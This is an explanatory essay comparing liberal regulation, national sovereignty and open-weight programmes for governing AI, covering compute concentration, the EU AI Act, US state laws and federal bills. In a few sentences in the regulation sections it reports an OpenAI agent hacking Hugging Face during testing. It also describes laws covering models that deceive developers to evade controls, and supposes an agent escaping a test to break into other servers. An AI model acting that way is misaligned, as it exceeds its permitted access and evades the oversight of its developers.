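# Three political programmes for governing AI: liberal regulation, national sovereignty and open weights

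## What are the three programmes, and how concentrated is AI today?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, institutions and private rules that determine who may build and use AI, and on what conditions. It moved from specialist debate into ordinary politics after the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and three programmes now compete over it. Liberal regulators would leave AI to private companies and bind them by public rules. Nationalists want their own state to control AI. Libertarians, and many people who would not call themselves libertarian, want capable models released for anyone to run.

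All three programmes face an industry in which a few companies own most of the machinery. A programme's supporters could get everything they ask for on safety, sovereignty or freedom without changing that ownership. Whether ownership changes depends on which part of the industry their measures affect.

### The layers of the industry

AI reaches its users through five layers of business. The bottom layer is specialised chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, Google and Amazon design their own, AMD competes with Nvidia, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. Data centres house, power and cool the chips, and cloud companies rent out the capacity. The largest cloud and data-centre companies are called hyperscalers, here meaning Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Data is the text, code, images and records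 of use that a model learns from, and control of it is distributed differently from control of chips.

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its data well, and inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both require computing capacity, or compute. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier laboratories are the companies or divisions that build them. The last step is applications, which include chatbots, coding tools, and agents that carry out tasks for users.

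One company can work at every layer. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell applications, but rent nearly all the hardware they use.

Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed cloud, so the developer can monitor use, change the price or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, but the developer usually withholds the training data and the full training code. A fully open-source model comes with the data and code too, which in principle lets others rebuild it from scratch. Other companies can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training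 their own model on its outputs.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs enough hardware to run it. GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2026, has 744 billion weights, also called parameters. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. A standard Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading one copy of the model takes about ten chips.

### The three programmes

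Liberal regulation leaves AI in private hands but binds developers through general laws, testing and independent oversight. Legislatures, regulators and courts set the limits on what companies may build. Supporters expect competition to bring better and cheaper products but not safety, because a company that skimps on safety keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm. They trust the state to write and enforce rules that apply to everyone alike, but not to own or direct AI development, so they want independent regulators and a right of appeal. Most would accept open release of models below some level of danger and attach conditions above it. Examples of liberal regulation include the European Union's AI Act and the AI laws of California and New York. The state laws have prompted debate in Washington over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

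Under the national sovereignty programme, AI is a national asset that the state must control, supply or be able to deny to others. The government decides, and companies act as its suppliers or instruments. Nationalists care most about competition between states, so they welcome rivalry among domestic firms only while it speeds the country up. They trust their own state a great deal and foreign states hardly at all. Many want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and govern without permission from another state or a foreign company. They judge open release by who gains from it. A government may want its own companies' models used worldwide and still impose export controls on whatever it would rather keep. These controls require a licence before a technology reaches foreign places or persons.

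The open-weights programme seeks to check the power of both companies and states by letting people release and use models freely, with few prior restrictions. Whoever downloads a model decides what to do with it. The programme relies mainly on competition. If dozens of firms can offer the same model, none of them can charge a monopoly price or cut a customer off from it, and no government can steer the technology by pressuring a few suppliers. Supporters generally trust the state to punish wrongdoing afterwards, but trust it much less to license models beforehand. They treat open release as the default and expect anyone who wants an exception to justify it.

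These are simplified types, and most governments, parties and companies combine them. For example, in July 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and more than 100 companies signed it (Milton Mueller, Internet Governance Project, 2026). The letter used a nationalist premise to support a libertarian conclusion.

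### How earlier typologies divide the field

The best-known earlier scheme, from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), sorts by jurisdiction into a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. The rights-driven model is close to liberal regulation and the state-driven model to national sovereignty. The market-driven model matches open weights less well, since a government that leaves companies alone also lets them keep their weights closed. The bigger difference is that Bradford ties each model to a jurisdiction, and jurisdictions have since changed their approaches. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the book useful but dated. It argues that US federal policy has moved closer to China's approach by shifting towards state influence over the whole industry.

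The two axes of CERRE's own scheme are the state's direct control over AI and the concentration of private power. China combines strong state control with private firms that serve state objectives. The EU strongly regulates concentrated private power through the AI Act, and CERRE would like it to move towards moderate control over a more dispersed industry. People tend to merge the two axes in political arguments, but a state can gain a great deal of power over AI companies without those companies getting any smaller.

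Mueller, writing in August 2026, classifies stories about AI rather than classifying governments. In one story, AI might escape human control, so the world should slow down and act together. In another, nations are in a race, so each should speed up and hold back its rivals. Mueller thinks the two contradict each other and that American policy has tried to follow both. Among other evidence, he cites an executive order of 2 June 2026 that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, and the mandatory export controls that the government imposed on two Anthropic models ten days later and lifted on 30 June. He prefers a third account, in which AI is one more stage in the digitisation of a global economy and markets discipline it like any other industry. The race story supports national sovereignty almost directly. The safety story supports liberal regulation, but it can also justify much stronger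 controls than most liberals want. Mueller's market account is closest to the open-weights programme, though it doesn't require anybody to release anything.

A fourth scheme shows how mixed the open camp is. In the Atlantic Council's *Five AI management strategies*, the philosopher Kieron O'Hara and the computer scientist Wendy Hall distinguish an "open" strategy of shared innovation for the public good from a "commercial" one that follows investors and a "hacking" one that uses software against authority. Supporters of open weights include people of all three kinds, who agree on releasing the model but on little else.

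### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

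These percentages are based on computing capacity measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Google's total was around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of which came from its own TPU chips.

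Public records of who holds which chips are patchy, so Epoch AI estimates holdings from financial data. It first estimates the total number of chips from the chip designers' reported revenue and typical prices, then divides Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have published guesses at each company's share. Epoch AI checks those guesses against the companies' capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to 13%. It also allows for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay, and counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies. Finally, it runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and uses the median result as the headline figure.

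This count leaves plenty of room for error. It includes a chip once the vendor books the revenue, which may be months before the chip is running. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, which may be numerous, though Epoch AI doubts they could close much of the gap. It also leaves out foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Some data centres have joint owners. The H100-equivalent reflects theoretical peak speed and ignores memory and software, so comparisons between different makes of chip are only approximate, as Epoch AI notes.

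Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million from all makers. An error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales would therefore change their share of world compute by about three points. The finding that five companies own a large majority of it would probably still hold, but the eight-point rise since early 2024 is less certain, particularly because there is little evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025.

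### Who uses it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use, as distinct from ownership, at five frontier laboratories in December 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

| Laboratory | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
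| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other laboratory but owned very little of it. The estimate of its compute is also one of the better supported. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure, 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it draws on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The ranges for the Google and Meta laboratories are wide because neither parent company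 discloses how it divides its chips between frontier research, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, under a third of all the chips sold, but many of the chips sold were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million were operating and concludes that the five laboratories together probably used less than half of them. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, robotics, biology and many other uses. The frontier laboratories therefore accounted for a smaller share of compute use than the hyperscalers did of compute ownership.

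### Nvidia and the money going in

Nearly all of these companies depend on Nvidia to some degree, and on the figures above it had designed about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier, and its gross margin was about 75%. Developers of open models also rely on Nvidia. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a Hugging Face review of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform, found that many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Among the notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Huawei chips. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face.

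Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of that quarter's data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. That portion had almost tripled in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by only about 70%. This is some evidence against the idea that the largest owners' lead must keep growing, but it's weaker than it looks because smaller clouds such as CoreWeave rent their chips to companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

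Few states could match the largest technology companies' capital spending for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times that of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Larger published totals cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX and gives a total of up to $828 billion, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* includes Oracle and projects $770 billion from the trend. Not all of the money goes into AI, and a good part of Amazon's pays for warehouses.

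### Why compute concentrates

Fixed costs explain much of this concentration. Research and training cost the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill was split about evenly between research and serving customers, which implies that it spent roughly $8 billion on research, or about $8 for each of its billion or so users. A rival with 10 million users would have to spend $800 per user to match that.

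Because of their size, hyperscalers also pay less per chip than the average buyer. The biggest can avoid part of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, which only makes sense for a company that will use them in very large numbers. Hyperscalers also have several uses for the same hardware. Google can rent a chip to a customer, give it to DeepMind or use it to rank advertisements, so it is less likely to leave expensive machines idle than a start-up with a single product.

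Scarcity then favours buyers who can commit early and in bulk. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) summarises rough estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for the output of AI models is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold. By May 2026, chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, and even Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Electricity is also a constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips sold by the time of a January 2026 count needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

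Use of compute may soon become as concentrated as its ownership. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's operating compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, their share after *t* years would be 0.20 × (4/3)^*t*, or about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and these growth rates would require ever larger sums of money.

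Those sums are already straining the companies' finances. Hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly all their 2026 operating cash flow on capital investment (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*), and in the third quarter Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on investment than their operations brought in. The build-out would slow if lenders and shareholders lost patience. But a slump would not necessarily spread ownership more widely, because companies with other profitable businesses are the most likely to survive one.

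CERRE is less worried about private power. It argues that the industry beyond frontier models is more fragmented than policymakers assume, and that models may become a commodity that many firms can supply. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. The argument has some support for models, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on Epoch AI's capability index since January 2026. The ownership figures for compute are evidence against it.

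### Four ways to act on concentration

A measure can change who owns the resource. A government might break up a company, buy a stake in one or build a public data centre, and a new private entrant can also shift ownership. This is the expensive option at present prices. Just 1% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000, about a third of what SpaceXAI was using.

Access can change without a change in ownership. A rule might oblige cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms, or a public programme might pay for researchers' computing time. Export controls are designed to narrow access. Publishing a model's weights opens access to the model but does not change access to chips. OpenAI's position shows how valuable access can be without ownership. It also shows that such access depends on the owner's willingness to renew it.

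Other measures are conduct rules, which limit what owners may do with their assets. Examples include a duty to test a model before release, a ban on favouring one's own products, and an order to refuse certain customers. Even strict conduct rules can leave every chip, contract and dollar of profit with the same company. They can also strengthen its position if smaller rivals find them harder to meet.

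The remaining option is to change who receives the income, through taxes, royalties, price limits or a public share in profits. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity, and a tax on such rents would redistribute money but leave the machines where they are. A 10% levy on Nvidia's operating income of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would have raised nearly $8 billion, but Nvidia would still have decided who got the next chips.

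## What does liberal regulation propose, and what does it assume?

Liberal regulation starts from the gap between what an AI accident costs the company responsible and what it costs everyone else. Suppose $50 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the company might pay for only a fifth of the damage, perhaps because victims could not trace the harm to its model or because the bill exceeded its assets. The testing would then save the company an expected $20 million, so a company that cared only about profit would skip it.

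A government can close this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage or by requiring the test, and many liberal proposals do some of both. They also cover harms that are hard to see. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair. If nobody can detect the unfairness, the system's seller loses no business over it.

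Accidents during testing have strengthened the case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the model platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself." Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and failed.

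Liberals still want AI companies to stay private. They expect private firms to innovate faster, and they don't want the officials who judge a model's safety to own it as well. General law also restrains those officials, because a legislature sets the rules in advance and a court can overturn an agency's decision. Deals between companies and politicians lack these protections. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that top AI executives signed a safety accord on 29 September 2026 with President Donald Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord is voluntary, so either side can withdraw.

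### A developer's duties in the European Union

Alder is a hypothetical American company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Its current model has 200 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard approximation is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training took about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to Alder once it offers the model in the EU, even though Alder is an American company. Alder must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give businesses the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

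Above 10^25 training operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. If the presumption stands, Alder has further duties:

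- It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office.
- It must protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

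Suppose Alder instead released its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights, architecture and usage information public. For a smaller model, this would remove the duties to keep technical documentation and inform downstream businesses, but Alder would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so Alder's model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would carry the same duties as a closed one.

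On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Alder, 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

Weeks earlier, the EU had relaxed other parts of the Act through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, lightened some duties for smaller organisations and banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.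 It left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans, including social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| The new ban on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material | Takes effect in December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
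| The same duties for models on sale before August 2025 | Apply from August 2027 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

If Alder also sold a tool for sorting job applications, it would therefore have 16 more months before the high-risk rules applied. Critics of the Act wanted more than a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

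### The same developer in three American states

Alder's next model has a trillion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, training would take about five weeks. The model crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations that California and New York use to identify frontier developers. Both states place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

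California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires Alder to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures its weights. With each new frontier model, Alder must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

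SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Alder must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. State laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while a June 2026 federal draft did not require harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. But if an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, Alder might have no duty to report it.

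New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register with the state. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, also covers large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require these developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework, which a regulator can't learn just by reading the framework.

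The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine Alder up to $1 million per violation, an amount Alder earns in about 26 minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the caps in the three state laws are all between $1 million and $3 million, while the June federal draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. Under that draft, a violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million.

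The effect of these laws will depend largely on how officials apply them. A state that accepts vague frameworks will learn little from them, whatever the statute requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Three federal bills

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. By early December 2026 its members had put forward three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

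| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests models | Rule before release | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | None |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | The developer needs approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The regulator can set them |

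Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would have an independent organisation check its new model and could then release it unless the government intervened. Under MONITOR, Alder would have to wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, even though the June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

SAFE would affect Alder much earlier, because government evaluators would work inside the company and test the model before Alder used it internally. The regulator could limit how fast Alder's models gained capabilities, or how much compute and other resources Alder used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. In practice, it could ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people. Alder would also be liable for unintended actions that its models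 took against third parties.

SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Alder's compute quadrupled each year, it would grow eightfold in that time.

None of the three bills is law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the bills' chances in the Congress that meets in January, but Democrats alone would fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

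### Disclosure or licensing?

The bills reopen an old disagreement among liberals. Some would require companies to disclose what they are doing and punish them for lying or breaking their commitments. Others would require them to get permission before releasing a dangerous model.

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, including OpenAI. Support then shifted toward published safety frameworks, around which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after a fight over its safety requirements and the liability it would have created. State legislators responded with bills, including SB 53, that relied more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

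Disclosure requires the government to know less. Alder knows its model best, so it writes the first version of the rules, and outsiders can compare them with its competitors' rules. Under SB 53, California can also fine the company for breaking its own published framework. Disclosure leaves less room for political favouritism too, since no official can delay a release to punish the company for annoying the president. The drawback is that Alder can comply with the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

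Licensing can stop a dangerous model before it does damage. This matters most when the damage would be irreversible, because fining the developer afterwards would not undo a pandemic or remove weights that people have already downloaded. But refusing a safe model also does harm, which is hard to see because it consists of benefits that nobody received. Officials who expect blame for accidents but not for delays will tend to be too cautious. Licensing is therefore the better choice when the possible harm is very large and permanent, and tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Without such tests, it mostly adds delay.

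A middle option would let the government block a model only when it can show a serious danger, and liberals disagree about how serious that danger must be. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic described the draft's contents as "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. The figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the risks a company must write about. They are much more demanding as a condition for blocking a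 model, because the government would have to show before release that the model could do that much harm.

Lawsuits are another route. In October a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In the opening example, easier lawsuits would raise the company's share of the damage from a fifth towards the whole, and once that share passed a half, the test would save the company more than it cost. Officials wouldn't need to know which tests to order. Liability works poorly for the worst disasters, though, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage.

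### What the programme takes for granted

Liberal regulation assumes that competition will continue under the rules, but most of the rules do little to sustain it. Nearly all the duties above govern conduct, so they leave Alder in control of its chips. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the state would have to fund it. The EU leaves dispersing private power to competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and users. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, trace the gap to the AI Act's origins in product-safety law. Regulators who check products as they reach the market pay little attention to who controls the infrastructure behind them.

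CERRE notes that a state can monitor a few firms more easily than many, but that powerful firms are better able to capture the state, that is, to influence its decisions in their own interests. Regulators may have to trade off having few companies to watch against having a competitive market.

Regulation also works only if companies stay within reach of the law. The EU and the American states can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions on access to their customers, and few companies would give up a market the size of Europe or California. But a developer can hold back a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a multimodal version of its Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, where rules on commercial release have much less effect. California's reports on internal use partly address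 this, and SAFE's testing before internal deployment would go further.

The rules also depend on regulators being able to tell which models are dangerous. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its developer's technical report. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption and a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws, yet the model rivalled leading closed models of its time on many tests.

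The Commission can correct for this by designating a model that falls below the threshold, but it must first find out what the model can do. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If Alder's evaluators cannot get the model to help with a biological weapon, the model may be unable to help, or the evaluators may not have found the right prompt.

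### Can regulators keep up?

The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan, while the companies it supervises are among the richest in the world. Opponents of regulation argue that such a small team will always lag behind the companies, and that its rules will be written for last year's models. The objection is most serious for licensing, because an agency that cannot test a model in time must either delay the release or approve a model it doesn't understand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a rule requiring models to pass tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, will be only as strong as the centre's capacity to run them.

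One reply is to use independent auditors. Legislators set the goals, private specialists develop the tests, and the government supervises the specialists. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement, published by Capitol Releases, on the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Auditors can pay higher salaries than a government agency and revise their methods without waiting for a new law. The Trump administration is also turning to auditors, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

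But an auditor that depends on Alder for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Competition among auditors could make this worse if Alder could choose the one most likely to pass it. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. A regulator could assign auditors to companies, pay them from a common levy, or make them liable for negligent reports. Annual audits are also slow for an industry that releases several models a year, so they are better suited to checking a company's procedures than to clearing each model.

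Evaluators who work inside the company can move faster. They can watch a model during training and see results the company would rather not publish, which is why Schiff calls for independent monitors within AI companies and SAFE would install government ones. But evaluators inside a company could defer to it too much. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, and David Beim's 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to those banks. Rotating the evaluators and letting them report directly to the regulator would reduce that risk.

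Staffing is less of a problem than it first appears because there are few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. Twenty evaluators for each laboratory would make a staff of 100, nearly three times the size of the EU's unit. Even at $1 million per evaluator, this would cost $100 million a year, or 0.5% of Alder's revenue alone.

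## Would regulation weaken the largest companies or protect them?

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, spends $25 million a year on 50 evaluators, security engineers and lawyers to comply with AI law. That is about 0.1% of its revenue. If a rival with $100 million in revenue needed the same team, it would cost the rival 25% of its revenue. Many opponents of liberal regulation therefore think it protects the largest companies. Supporters think it restrains them, because the heaviest duties fall on the developers of the most powerful models.

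### How rules could protect incumbents

The argument that regulation protects the largest companies starts with fixed costs. A risk assessment takes about as much work for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a billion, so it adds to the advantage that large developers already get from spreading their training costs over more users. Delay also favours large companies. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits three months for approval uses up $15 million before it sells anything, while Alder can fund itself from its existing products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of deregulation, sets out both complaints but expresses doubt that compliance costs put start-ups out of business.

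Large companies also have lawyers who have dealt with regulators for years. A bank worried about its own liability may prefer a supplier with such lawyers, even if a smaller firm's model is just as good.

Regulation may also protect large companies because they can help write the details. Legislatures leave many technical questions to codes of practice and standards committees, and large companies can afford to send engineers to the meetings. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that just over half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. A company can benefit without deceiving anyone, because its engineers can propose the methods it already uses, which its competitors then have to adopt.

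Companies may also capture regulators, perhaps because officials rely on the industry for information or future jobs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that companies can capture auditors too, and that compliance costs can reinforce market concentration.

If regulation reliably protected the largest AI companies, they would presumably ask for more of it. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, but a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Their opposition is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't protect them, because a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

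### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates concern the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical €170,000 system would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on verification, or 5–9% of the system's price in total. A supporting study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain.

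The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. That amount is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance for a firm that starts without such a system. It is a plausible bad case for a small supplier, but a poor estimate of what the average one would pay.

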